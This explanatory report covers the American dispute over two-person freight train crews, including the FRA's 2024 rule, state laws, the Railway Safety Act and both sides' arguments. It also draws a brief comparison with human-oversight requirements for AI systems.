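# How rules requiring human presence in automated systems get relaxed: the case of railway crew size

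## Train crews, automation and the rules that require a person on board

A crew minimum is a law, regulation or labour agreement that requires at least a certain number of people to operate a train. Railways have had such minimums for more than a century, and most have loosened as machines took over the work. The usual American freight crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to about two by the end of the 1990s, according to *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2022), a rule proposed by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the American railway safety regulator.

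The current dispute is over reducing train crews from two people to one. In 2024 the FRA adopted a rule that requires two by default and allows one under certain conditions, and a federal appeals court upheld it in August 2026. The dispute raises a broader question: when machines take over part of a required person's work, on what grounds do legislators, regulators and companies keep, loosen or drop the requirement? Railway managers and unions have been arguing about this since the end of steam. Rules that require a person to supervise an AI system raise the same question, and most of them are only a few years old.

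### Who does what on a freight train

The engineer (in Britain, the driver) performs nearly every action that moves or stops the train, but the conductor is in command. The conductor manages the consist (the cars that make up the train), talks to dispatchers and track workers, and deals with problems on the way, such as mechanical failures. When the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the 2024 rule, it also named some physical duties for the second person: securing a train with hand brakes, handling track switches that can't be operated remotely, and obtaining track authorities, which are permissions to occupy a stretch of line.

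Automation has added tasks to the conductor's job as well as removing some. Cab equipment has grown more complex, and the Federal Railroad Administration points out that a conductor can respond to the equipment's prompts and read its displays aloud while the engineer operates the controls.

Two older jobs have largely disappeared. The fireman fed coal to a steam locomotive. Brakemen originally set the brakes on each car by hand. Later they threw switches, coupled cars and kept watch from the caboose, the crew's car at the rear.

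The FRA credits four changes in technology with making the smaller crew possible. The end of steam meant the fireman no longer had a fire to tend. Portable radios let someone at the rear report to the front, so the conductor could move from the caboose to the lead locomotive, and eventually the brakeman's job disappeared. The end-of-train device, a unit on the last car that monitors pressure in the brake pipe, removed the need for anyone to ride at the rear. Better train control, including systems that show signals inside the cab or stop a train automatically, guarded against human error.

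This explains what became possible, but not when it happened or who set the terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Freight Rail Automation* (2026) notes that crew sizes have mostly been set by collective bargaining. Firemen rode on diesel locomotives for years, even though there was no coal fire to tend.

Crews have already shrunk further in rail yards. Over the past quarter century, it has become common for one person to sort cars by remote control, at speeds that federal rules cap at 15 miles per hour. On the main line, a person who works a train alone must hold federal certificates as both engineer and conductor.

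### Where a crew minimum sits, and who can change it

A statute, a regulation or a labour agreement can set a minimum crew size, and which of these sets it largely determines who can relax it and what they have to show.

A statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a higher law overrides it, and legislatures are slow to revisit old ones. Arizona's "full crew" law requires the crew of a steam train (an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and a flagman) on certain passenger, mail and express trains of fewer than six cars. Statutes in California, Washington and Nevada require at least two people on certain trains. Massachusetts lets a state department order a bigger crew after a hearing, which moves the decision from legislators to officials.

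Congress has not yet set a required crew size, though it has come closer. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54–11 to add a two-person mandate to a transport bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). Another bill, H.R. 9409, would require an engineer physically inside the control cab of any train outside a yard, and would restrict the FRA's power to waive that requirement. Regulators usually use waivers to loosen a rule without repealing it, so the restriction would leave more of that decision to Congress.

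Agencies make regulations under powers granted by a legislature. A regulation is easier to reverse than a statute, but the agency must give reasons that will hold up in court. An American agency must publish a proposal, take comments and explain its decision. A court can set the result aside if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority, although judges give agencies considerable discretion. *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the 2024 rule, recounts how freely the FRA has changed its position. The agency proposed a crew rule in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019, and adopted a new rule in 2024 after another court had thrown out the withdrawal.

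A regulation can also allow exceptions to its own requirements. The 2024 rule has standing exceptions for some trains, such as those loading at a mine at 10 miles per hour or less. It also lets the FRA permit one-person trains case by case, through a procedure called special approval.

Federal regulation can override, or preempt, state statutes on the same subject. The FRA expects its 2024 rule to preempt state crew laws. In 2019 it tried to preempt them by declining to make a rule, which would have left no public minimum in force anywhere. A federal decision can therefore remove a crew minimum that a state has written into law.

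A labour agreement binds only the railroad and the union that signed it. They can change it for any reason whenever both agree, without proving anything about safety to each other or to the public. Usually the union accepts a smaller crew in exchange for pay, job guarantees or severance. Many railroads prefer to settle crew size this way. TRA, a Texas railroad trade association, objects that a government mandate would "upend meaningful collective bargaining".

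Company practice ranks below all of these and is not binding. The Indiana Rail Road, a regional line of about 250 miles, began running one-person trains under limits it chose. Its lone operators worked nine to ten hours where the law allowed twelve, most had set five-day schedules, and most of their trains carried a single commodity such as coal or grain. The FRA found that these limits had contributed to the railroad's good safety record. It also observed in 2022 that no federal requirement stopped the company from dropping them.

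The requirement for a person to be present is sometimes unwritten. In a footnote to its 2022 proposal, the FRA acknowledged that its regulations did not explicitly require a human operator on a train. The drafters had assumed there would be one. Such an assumption can lapse without anyone deciding to end it, because there is no text to amend.

### How much of the driving a machine does

Engineers describe train automation with a standard scale, the grades of automation, which runs from a driver in full control to a train with no staff on board. The scale assigns each basic function of running a train either to staff or to a technical system. The table below condenses the version in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from the British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road.

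| Grade | Name | What technical systems do | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On-sight operation | Control the points (track switches) | Everything else |
| 1 | Non-automated operation | Secure the route, keep trains apart, supervise speed in part | Drive, watch the track, work the doors, handle emergencies |
| 2 | Semi-automated operation | Secure the route, keep trains apart, ensure safe speed | Watch the track from the cab, work the doors, handle emergencies |
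| 3 | Driverless operation | All driving, including braking for obstacles and people | Ride on the train, supervise it, handle emergencies, sometimes work the doors |
| 4 | Unattended operation | All routine functions | Help with emergencies from a control centre, where the design calls for it |

London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, corresponds roughly to grade 3 and could technically run at grade 4. The Glasgow Subway began as a fully manual system in the nineteenth century, and its current upgrade is intended to reach grade 4. The British regulator expects the new system in any such change to perform at least as well as the people it replaces, which is close to the American standard for one-person crews.

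The scale comes from an international standard for urban railways, where trains run on closed tracks to a fixed pattern, so it applies only loosely to freight. The best-known driverless freight operation shares many of those features. The mining company Rio Tinto runs iron ore trains over roughly 1,200 miles of its own track in Western Australia, with few road crossings and no passenger trains. Staff at an operations centre in Perth, nearly 1,000 miles away, monitor the trains, and people generally ride in the cab only when a train enters or leaves a port. The Congressional Research Service finds no comparable self-contained system among American long-haul freight routes.

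An ordinary American freight train is at about grade 1, since the engineer still drives and watches the track. The grades do not depend on crew size. A grade 1 train can carry five people or one, and American crews shrank from five to two while the trains stayed at the bottom of the scale. The argument over the second crew member is therefore mostly about the aids and safeguards around a human driver, and only marginally about driverless trains.

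### Positive train control and the alerter

Two safeguards come up constantly in that argument. The first, positive train control (PTC), is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, entry into work zones, and movement through switches left in the wrong position. In 2008, after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, Congress ordered railroads to install it. By the end of 2020 it was working on all 57,536 route miles where the law requires it, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. These include the busier main lines of the largest freight companies, known as Class I railroads, and most lines with regular passenger service.

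The equipment continuously calculates the train's stopping distance from its speed and weight, the gradient and curvature of the track, and any speed restrictions ahead. If the train is about to break a limit, PTC first warns the engineer. If the engineer does not respond in time, it applies the brakes and can escalate to an emergency application. The engineer cannot cancel this braking, and the train must come to a full stop before the brakes release, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026). PTC supplements the existing signals and dispatchers' instructions, and it does none of the conductor's work on the ground.

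The alerter is a simpler device. It monitors whether the engineer is doing anything. After a set period without activity it sounds and flashes an alarm, and if the engineer still does not respond it brakes the train to a stop. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets the length of the warning cycle, in seconds, at 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. That makes 40 seconds at 60 miles per hour and 80 seconds at 30. Multiply the time by the speed and the answer is always the same: the train covers two-thirds of a mile. (Below 20 miles per hour the formula gives way to a flat interval of about two minutes.)

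The alerter detects activity, which is not quite the same as attention, because an engineer can reset it out of habit. The 2024 rule still requires railroads to fit a working alerter wherever one person runs a freight train alone under its provisions. The device can detect that the engineer has fallen asleep or become ill, which is part of what a second crew member would do.

### What a rule can demand of the required person

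A human-presence requirement is any rule that a person must be present while an automated system operates, or be able to intervene in it. Crew minimums originally covered people needed for manual work, such as the fireman who shovelled coal on a locomotive. As machines took over manual work, more of the crew's remaining job was watching, communicating and stepping in when something failed, and crew minimums gradually became human-presence requirements.

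The corresponding phrase in AI policy is "human in the loop". Broadly, it means that an automated system's decision takes effect only after a person has approved it, or while a person can still stop it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) would reserve the phrase for the first case, where the person acts as a gate. They call a person who can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself a switch, and describe that person as "on" the loop. The distinction is useful on a railway, partly because the roles there are often reversed, as under PTC, where the human drives and the machine acts as the switch.

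Whichever term a rule uses, it can demand three different things, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

A rule can require a person to be physically present. The American crew rule does this in terms that an inspector can mostly verify by looking. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), the second crew member may ride outside the locomotive cab, but must stay on the train except when a duty requires stepping off, and must be able to talk directly with the engineer.

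A rule requiring human presence can require that the person be able to intervene, with a brake valve or override button within reach, the authority to use it and enough time to do so. People can sometimes intervene from a remote control centre, and being on board does not guarantee that a person can. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone inside to correct it.

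A rule can also require someone to check what the system is doing and judge whether it is right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and on that division most of the work comes before anyone touches a control. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that effective assessment needs judgment at least partly independent of the system being checked.

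Failure to meet this demand is the hardest to notice. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own). After enough requests for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, so each approval is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense but no longer works as a check.

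Rule-makers usually want a safety check, but they write the rule to require a person because inspectors can count people. The requirement can therefore stay in force after the reason for it has gone. A railroad might also remove the second crew member and preserve the check by other means, such as a dispatcher or a better machine. The parties to the American dispute disagree about whether railroads have done so.

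There are three main positions on crew size. Rail unions and some lawmakers want at least two people on every train for safety. Railroad associations and free-market groups such as the National Taxpayers Union (*Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*) reject any fixed minimum because they see no substantial data that a mandated second person is necessary for safety. The third position, which the FRA wrote into its special approval procedure, is that one person may run a train if the evidence shows the operation is at least as safe as it would be with two.

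## The case for requiring two people on every train

Two unions, SMART-TD and the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), lead the campaign for a fixed minimum crew size. SMART-TD is the transportation division of a union of sheet metal, air, rail and transport workers, and it represents train employees at every Class I railroad. BLET is part of the Teamsters. Together they represent the vast majority of American train crews, and firefighters, dispatchers, track workers and several states support them. They made most of their arguments in written comments on the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) 2022 proposal and at a public hearing that December. The FRA summarised both when it issued the final rule.

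### What the second person does

Much of the unions' case follows from the fact that an engineer can't easily leave the cab. BLET's witness at the hearing, who had driven freight trains for 18 years, said that an engineer working alone must first disable the locomotive's controls, set the air brakes, secure the locomotive and train with hand brakes, and confirm that nothing will roll. The engineer can't skip the hand brakes, because federal rules do not let a railroad rely on air brakes to hold an unattended train. If a train with a conductor on board makes an unplanned stop, one person can go and look at the problem while the other stays at the controls. The unions say such stops are routine.

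A second crew member matters most in an emergency. If a stopped train is blocking a road that an ambulance needs to cross, one person can uncouple the cars at the crossing and the other can then pull the front of the train clear. A lone engineer would have to secure the train before doing both jobs. The International Association of Fire Fighters told the FRA that its members rely on train crews to separate cars and to tell them what the train is carrying. If the only crew member is hurt, firefighters may not get that information.

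Some railroads would replace the onboard conductor with a ground-based one who drives to whichever train needs help. One Class I railroad showed a video of this at the hearing. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 37 unions, objected that the video assumed ideal conditions, with a site that was easy to find and reach, and that someone coming from elsewhere would probably arrive very late. However, some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, so a conductor in the lead locomotive may have to walk a mile and a half to reach a crossing near the middle. A colleague in a truck could get there sooner if a good road runs beside the track, but may be no help at all if there is no road.

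The second person in the cab is there to catch mistakes. The unions say they want PTC as a tool for the crew. It does not detect washouts, rockslides, fires, vehicles or pedestrians, which a conductor watching the track can see. The unions also argue that PTC has made the engineer's job harder in some ways. When a dispatcher refers to an instruction over the radio, the engineer may have to switch between displays to find it. Many long trains have extra locomotives further back, which the engineer controls through a computer, and this takes more attention away from the view ahead. Fuel-saving software does not account for bad weather, so the engineer sometimes has to override it.

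One of SMART-TD's witnesses, a conductor with 18 years' experience, described a gap in the automation. He had worked on a train whose PTC system let the crew proceed although nobody had entered the number of axles. Such missing data could make PTC's braking less reliable. This testimony is useful because a regulator can check it.

The same witness, a former U.S. Navy combat medic, said he had several times needed to have colleagues taken off trains because they were ill or exhausted. He said people working alone do not take themselves off. An alerter reduces this risk, but it can't detect that an engineer who is still pressing buttons looks unwell, and it can't give first aid.

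The strongest of these arguments is the one about physical tasks, which need a person on the ground and sometimes people in two places at once. The argument about distraction is a weaker case for a permanent minimum, because if badly designed screens overload the engineer, a railroad could fix the screens instead of adding a conductor to read them.

### Accidents too rare to wait for

Railroads often reply that no data show that two-person crews are safer. SMART-TD's president told the hearing that no data show that one-person freight crews are safer either. The two unions added in their joint comment that even where accidents are uncommon, one can do enough damage to justify an extra safeguard. They could point to the recent disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where a runaway oil train with a one-person crew killed 47 people in 2013. If accidents on that scale happen only once in many years,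 it would take several more to show whether smaller crews make them more likely.

The FRA accepted a version of this reasoning. It argued that the rule would make at least one foreseeable kind of accident less likely, even if that kind of accident had never yet occurred. Its example was a train that keeps running after a lone engineer becomes unresponsive, in a locomotive without a device to stop it. An alerter is such a device and would also address that case, so the example supports requiring some safeguard, but not necessarily a second person.

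The precautionary argument also sets no obvious limit on crew size. A third crew member would add another pair of eyes, but the unions are not asking for one. Their joint comment calls two-person crews "the safest and most efficient way to operate", which means that they too consider cost and accept some limit on how many staff to add for safety.

The better argument for acting early is that the conductor's job would be hard to restore. The FRA said that without a crew rule, its main power over one-person freight trains would be to issue emergency orders, potentially after a serious accident. By then a railroad might have stopped recruiting conductors, and it couldn't train and certify hundreds of new ones at short notice. Comments on the 2022 proposal support this point, since some commenters wanted more time to hire and train additional crew members, and the FRA extended its deadlines.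 A regulator who keeps the second person while the evidence is thin can still change course later, although legal minimums are also hard to undo, as Arizona's surviving rule for steam trains suggests.

### What 13,500 comments can prove

The FRA took comments for 146 days and logged about 13,576. More than 98.5 percent supported the proposal, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit noted when it ruled on the final rule in August 2026. Among people writing in their own names, about 13,377 were in favour and 64 against.

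SMART-TD's president told the hearing about a day when he was the engineer on a coal train and his conductor saw a young child on the track. The president blew the horn and rang the bell, but the boy did not move. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved until the child stepped aside. The president credits the conductor with saving the boy's life.

Lawyers for the Association of American Railroads (AAR), which represents the large freight companies, dismissed the comments in court as "anecdotes". According to SMART-TD (2025), its own lawyer replied that they were first-hand accounts from 13,000 trained railroaders. Neither description fits the record very well. The FRA estimated that more than half of the individual comments used a form letter from a union or another organised group. Using software, it found one text repeated 2,065 times. Form letters are evidence of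 little beyond how many people an organisation can mobilise. The commenters also included families and members of the public as well as railway workers.

The genuine accounts deserve more weight than the railroads' lawyers gave them. The story of the child shows that a second person can do something that neither the engineer nor PTC could have done then. A few such accounts are enough to establish that a task exists and that a plan for one-person trains has to deal with it, but not how often the task comes up, or how often a second person distracts the engineer or makes an error. The accounts are also a skewed sample, because SMART-TD publicises rescues and nobody writes up the thousands of trips on which the conductor had nothing unusual to do. SMART-TD's *3rd Annual Railroad Day on the Hill*, for example, reports that a conductor saved two people after a chain of accidents at an icy Michigan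 crossing.

The content of the comments mattered more than their number, because an American agency has to respond to significant objections but does not have to side with the majority. A court threw out the FRA's 2019 withdrawal partly because the agency had not addressed the safety concerns that most commenters had raised. In 2024 Amit Bose, then head of the FRA, said the comments had "raised legitimate safety concerns" that railroads had not adequately addressed on their own (Progressive Railroading, 2024). Yet several of the main changes that the FRA made after reading the comments favored the railroads. It dropped a flat ban on one-person trains carrying certain hazardous materials, simplified the risk assessment, and excused many smaller railroads from doing one.

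### Safety or jobs

An obvious objection is that the unions are protecting their members' jobs. A legal minimum would replace a contractual guarantee that is running out. In Railway Age's *Minnesota Enacts Two-Person Crew Size Legislation*, Frank Wilner, a former official of the union, explained that each Class I railroad had an agreement guaranteeing one conductor and one engineer per train. The union had won those guarantees decades earlier in exchange for accepting smaller crews. Each agreement expires when the last conductor it protects leaves the railroad, and Wilner wrote that this was drawing closer.

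This explains why the unions want a law now, but it doesn't make them wrong about safety. The unions answer partly that crews are the people most exposed if something goes wrong on a one-person train. BLET's witness also accused the railroads of reducing crews to raise profits while cutting corners on safety. Both sides have money at stake, so neither side's motives are much evidence about safety.

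Support from people whose own jobs are not at stake should count for more. The dispatchers' union worried that a lone operator might not always be able to receive urgent instructions. The track workers' union wanted a certified engineer and conductor on every freight train on the general network, and firefighters were concerned about their own work at accident scenes. These groups are not fully independent, however, since the firefighters' union belongs to the same labour federation as the rail unions.

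BLET's demands after the August 2026 ruling show the mixture of motives more clearly. The 2024 rule requires a second crew member, who will typically be a conductor. BLET wants a statute that requires a certified engineer and a certified conductor, and its president, Mark Wallace, distinguished between "protecting a number" and protecting the qualified people who do the work. There is a sound safety reason for this, because a second person who can't secure a train or recognise a missed signal adds little to safety. That wording would also reserve the job for a particular craft, even if a railroad could train somebody else to do those tasks.

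### State crew laws

While federal policy went back and forth, the unions also sought crew-size laws in the states. Rhode Island's governor signed a two-person freight law on 23 July 2026, making the state, by BLET's count, the 14th with a crew-size law. Six of the 14 have acted since the start of 2023: Ohio, Kansas, New York, New Jersey, Virginia and Rhode Island.

The state measures vary in form and scope. Kansas acted by regulation, and Governor Laura Kelly said the rule would protect against fatigue and help prevent derailments, according to AP's *Kansas becomes the 10th state to require 2-person train crews* (2023). New York's law covers only the two larger classes of railroad, as FreightWaves' *New York becomes next state requiring 2-person freight train crews* reported. New Jersey included its requirement in a law on trains carrying hazardous materials, which also caps train length,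 according to Lassen's *Outgoing governor signs New Jersey rail regulation bill* (2026).

Whether a state requires two-person train crews can depend on who is governor. In 2024, Virginia's legislature passed a bill requiring them, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. The legislature passed the same bill again, and Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it on 13 April 2026, according to SMART-TD's *After two years, 2-PC becomes law in Virginia* (2026).

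The Maryland General Assembly's *Railroads* (2026) requires two people on freight trains that share a corridor with high-speed passenger or commuter trains, with fines of up to $25,000 for repeated wilful violations. The legislature passed it by 98–35 and 33–9, the governor vetoed it in May 2026, and legislators overrode the veto on 3 August. But the law takes effect only if New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia enact substantially similar laws. New York and Virginia already have crew laws of some kind, so Pennsylvania looks like the main obstacle. If the condition is still unmet on 1 October 2056, the law becomes void.

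Far fewer than 14 states may be able to enforce a minimum crew size. Railroads have challenged these laws in court, and a federal court struck down one in Illinois in 2021. In the FRA's view, preemption would also let states regulate only local hazards.

Preemption is a problem for supporters of two-person crews, because the federal rule they wanted could displace stricter state laws. California's utilities regulator opposed the proposal to the extent that it would weaken California's own law, and suggested that railroads should need a state agency's agreement before applying for an exemption. The Transportation Trades Department wanted a federal floor that states could exceed. Within SMART-TD, the Washington state board opposed preemption of stricter laws, while the Kansas board preferred a single national standard. In Illinois, which no longer had its own crew-size law, the union and the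 governor welcomed the federal rule as a replacement.

### The Railway Safety Act

Most of all, the unions want an act of Congress. SMART-TD has long argued for a statute and "not a reversible rule or regulation", as it wrote in *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act builds momentum*. That preference is easy to understand, given how often the FRA has reversed itself on crew size.

Supporters of two-person crews gained a chance to press their case after a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying vinyl chloride and other hazardous materials derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023. Senators from both parties, including J.D. Vance of Ohio, soon introduced a Railway Safety Act with a two-person minimum. The bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee on 10 May 2023, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act*, and then stalled.

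The East Palestine derailment is a poor argument for the crew requirement. The train had three crew members on board, and the National Transportation Safety Board did not fault them. It blamed an overheated wheel bearing, as Spotlight PA (2026) reported. Another part of the bill addresses that cause directly. It would require detectors for overheated bearings every 15 miles on average, compared with every 25 now, according to the *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His ‘Railway Safety Act’ Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill* from the Office of Congressman Chris Deluzio. Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat whose district lies just across the state line from East Palestine, sponsored the House version. His office says the crew minimum is meant to avoid having only one person on a train in an emergency, which is a respectable reason but has little to do with the derailment.

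Two versions of the bill failed to reach a Senate floor vote. BLET says its president, Wallace, met Vance, by then vice president, in August 2025 to revive the effort. Senators introduced a third version on 24 February 2026, and House sponsors followed a week later. The sponsors then decided to attach it to the periodic bill that renews federal transport programmes, which Congress has strong reasons to pass in some form.

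The first draft of that legislation, published on 17 May, left out the rail measure. Within days President Trump urged all Republicans on the House transport committee to vote to add it. Bloomberg Law linked his support to an effort to win union voters before the midterm elections. On 21 May the committee added the measure by 54 votes to 11. The AAR accused its backers of "hypocrisy", and railroads and other businesses said it would cost billions and raise consumer prices, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*.

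The vote is good evidence that two-person crews have support in both parties, but weaker evidence about the merits of requiring them, because members were voting on a package that also contained bearing detectors, inspection rules and money for firefighters.

The Senate was less receptive. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked senators to attach the Railway Safety Act to either the full transport bill or a short extension of existing law. Shelley Moore Capito, the West Virginia Republican who chairs the Environment and Public Works Committee, said she was leaning against putting it in an extension (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*).

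Congress then gave itself more time to negotiate a long-term transport bill by passing a stopgap law, which Trump signed on 2 September. The law funded the government until 11 December and extended existing transport programmes (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*). In early December 2026 the Railway Safety Act was still not law. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it a fourth time.

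## The case against a fixed minimum crew

Few opponents of a fixed minimum want one person on every train. In *A rebuttal*, Stephens (2024) interviewed Jim Vena, the chief executive of Union Pacific and a former brakeman and train driver. Vena said he had "never thought that the railroads could get down to a single person everywhere". He would decide line by line whether to take conductors out of the cab, depending on the terrain, road access and nearby communities.

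Opponents reject a minimum crew size set by government. They include the AAR, free-market groups, and the American Short Line and Regional Railroad Association, whose roughly 600 members run about 29 percent of the national freight network. In their view, railroads and unions should settle crew size between them, and anyone who wants to overrule their decision should first show that a second crew member prevents accidents.

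### "No data"

The Association of American Railroads builds its case on four official statements. In 2009 the FRA found "no factual evidence" to support a ban on one-person crews. In 2015 the National Transportation Safety Board said it had too little data to show that a second qualified person in the cab avoids accidents. In 2016 the FRA admitted that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe, and in 2019 it concluded that accident data did not support a crew rule.

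The industry also argues that if smaller crews were dangerous, some sign of it should have appeared by now. Derailments fell from over 3,000 in 1980 to fewer than 500 in 2010, according to figures from the engineer George Bibel that Fortune (2015) reported, and crews shrank to two over much the same period.

The first three statements report a lack of evidence, which doesn't favour either side. The evidence is missing because, as *Single Person Train Crews*, a pamphlet against the practice, points out, no Class I railroad has ever run its main-line trains with one-person crews. Even TRA, the Texas trade association, acknowledges that two people in the cab has been the recent norm on most Class I main-line trains. Only the railroads could have produced the missing data, and their contracts mostly stopped them from doing so.

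The 2019 statement is weaker than it looks. Ronald Batory, then head of the FRA, relied on a study by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, which found no concrete evidence that two people were safer than one. The AAR had paid for that study, as Trains reported. When the AAR now cites the 2019 conclusion as an independent federal finding, it is partly citing its own work. (A court later threw out the decision.)

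Some of the AAR's allies claim more than it does. The American Energy Alliance (2026) wrote of "extensive data showing no connection" between crew size and accidents. That is a much stronger claim than saying there is no data, and the AAR's four statements do not support it.

Railroads improved their track, radios and defect detectors while they were cutting crews, so the safety trend can't isolate the effect of crew size. It does show that earlier crew cuts did not cancel out the safety gains from those improvements. The AAR calls 2025 the safest year in the industry's history on several measures, but the main-line trains behind that record had two people on board.

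### Leaving it to the bargaining table

The AAR argues that crews went from five to three to two through negotiation under the Railway Labor Act, and that the next change should be negotiated too. Bargaining has advantages over regulation because the parties know the work in detail, can agree different terms for different lines, and can revise a bad deal without waiting for an agency or Congress. The National Taxpayers Union (2026) objects that the Railway Safety Act would give unions an employment structure "insulated from innovation" that they could not win through bargaining.

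In a brief to the appeals court that heard the challenge to the 2024 rule, the National Taxpayers Union Foundation (2024) lists three occasions, in 1963, 1981 and 1991, when Congress stepped into disputes over railway staffing. Each time, Congress helped management reduce crews or work rules. The foundation offers this history as proof that Congress has never favoured a minimum. That is a fair reading, but the same history makes it difficult to argue that Congress should stay out of these disputes on principle.

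A more serious problem is that the job a union trades away may also protect people who have no say in the contract, such as those who live beside the track or firefighters who attend a derailment. Bargaining is a good way to divide the gains from a smaller crew, but it makes nobody responsible for checking whether the smaller crew is safe.

### Freezing today's technology

The Association of American Railroads, a trade group, argues in its *Table of AAR Ideas for Reducing Regulatory Burdens* (2025) that the 2024 rule discourages railroads from building safety technology and "locks in the status quo". Equipment that could do the conductor's work is worth less to a railroad that must carry a conductor anyway, so fewer railroads will pay to develop it.

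Vena compares the dispute to the one over the caboose. In the 1980s sceptics insisted that a $4,500 box monitoring brake pressure could not replace the eyes, ears and noses of the men at the rear. Railroads addressed the objections one at a time and phased the caboose out. Senator Roger Wicker made a related complaint about the FRA's 2022 proposal, arguing that if the mere possibility of a new risk is enough to block a change, no change will be allowed. He suggested cheaper safeguards, such as more random drug and alcohol testing or cameras facing the crew.

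However, railroads installed PTC, the safety technology they most like to cite, because Congress ordered them to. Railroads also have reasons to improve equipment on two-person trains. For example, Union Pacific's version of PTC has a parking-brake feature that the FRA does not require, which applies the brakes fully if a stopped train starts to move.

The 2024 rule also lets railroads seek special approval for smaller crews. FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule* reports that the AAR calls this option "illusory". When Canadian National made a similar complaint, the Federal Railroad Administration replied that a railroad could use ground staff and PTC together to show that a one-person operation was safe enough. The AAR says it wants performance-based standards, and the "as safe or safer" test is one. Its real objection is to having to meet the standard in advance.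 The argument about frozen technology is stronger against the Railway Safety Act, because a crew size set by statute would be much harder to change.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2024) adds that the FRA reversed its 2019 position without new facts, and that businesses cannot plan around an agency that keeps changing its position. This complaint about the FRA is reasonable, but it is awkward for the railroads because the most stable option available is the statute they are fighting.

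### What the second person costs

Labour makes up about a third of a Class I railroad's operating costs, according to *Rail-Truck Competition in an Era of Automation Technology* (Burton, 2022), which the AAR submitted to the FRA. The railroads therefore have a large financial interest in smaller crews, regardless of whether those crews are as safe. The main public estimates of the savings all come from Oliver Wyman, but they differ greatly.

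| Who gives the figure | Amount | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Association of American Railroads, from a 2016 analysis | $264.7 million in savings over the first ten years | Railroads introduce one-person crews gradually |
| Stephens, lower scenario | $989 million in savings a year | Conductors leave only the trains that do not stop to pick up or drop off cars |
| Stephens, higher scenario | $1.97 billion in savings a year | Conductors leave all trains on high-density main lines |
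| National Taxpayers Union Foundation, from a 2015 analysis | Up to $2.5 billion in savings a year by 2029 | Automation arrives in stages and crews fall from two to one |
| Federal Railroad Administration, for the 2024 rule | $6.6 million in costs over ten years | Leaves out what railroads might have saved with smaller crews |

The AAR's own figure averages about $26 million a year, roughly a hundredth of the highest estimate. Much of the gap must come from differences in how quickly and how widely railroads are assumed to remove conductors, so each estimate means little without its assumptions.

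The industry's figures all measure savings that a railroad would give up. A mandate adds nothing to the wage bill for a Class I train that already carries two people. The foundation warns that a 10 percent rise in rail rates would cost consumers billions, but it still has to explain why keeping the present crew would raise rates. The crew requirement in the Railway Safety Act applies to Class I railroads, as Americans for Tax Reform's *Growing Number of Industries Come Out Against the Railway Safety Act* explains, and those railroads have almost no one-person main-line trains whose labor costs could double. The National Taxpayers Union's *Railway Safety Act Puts Special Interest Ahead of Taxpayer Interest* nonetheless describes the mandate as "a doubling of labor costs" wherever one person would be enough.

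A saving given up is still a cost, and the FRA's $6.6 million is too low as a measure of what the rule could cost in the long run. How much of the larger sums to blame on the rule is harder to say. Vena said in 2024 that Union Pacific's labour agreements would have prevented one-person crews even without it. The rule will start to cost the railroads serious money when those agreements run out or the unions agree to change them. (The railroads took their complaint about labour costs to court and lost in August 2026.)

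### The threat from driverless trucks

The railroads argue that if trucks no longer need drivers, trucking will become much cheaper and trains with two-person crews will lose freight to trucks. That would be bad for safety as well as for railroads. Burton reports that trucks, trains and ships each carry about a third of America's hazardous freight, measured in ton-miles (one ton moved one mile), but that trucks account for 87 percent of the incidents and 95 percent of the deaths.

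Burton estimated how much freight would move from rail to road if trucks were fully automated. The calculation starts from an average trucking cost of 11.3 cents per ton-mile in 2019 and cuts it by 29 percent, a middle estimate for full automation, to 8.0 cents. It then compares that price with what railroads earned on each type of freight over each range of distances, and assumes that freight moves to trucks wherever they are cheaper. It also assumes that coal stays on rail, train crews stay at two, and railroads find no other savings. On these assumptions, railroads lose about 8 percent of their non-coal traffic, and Burton gives an overall range of 7 to 14 percent. Burton calls this "an extreme case" and a probable upper bound.

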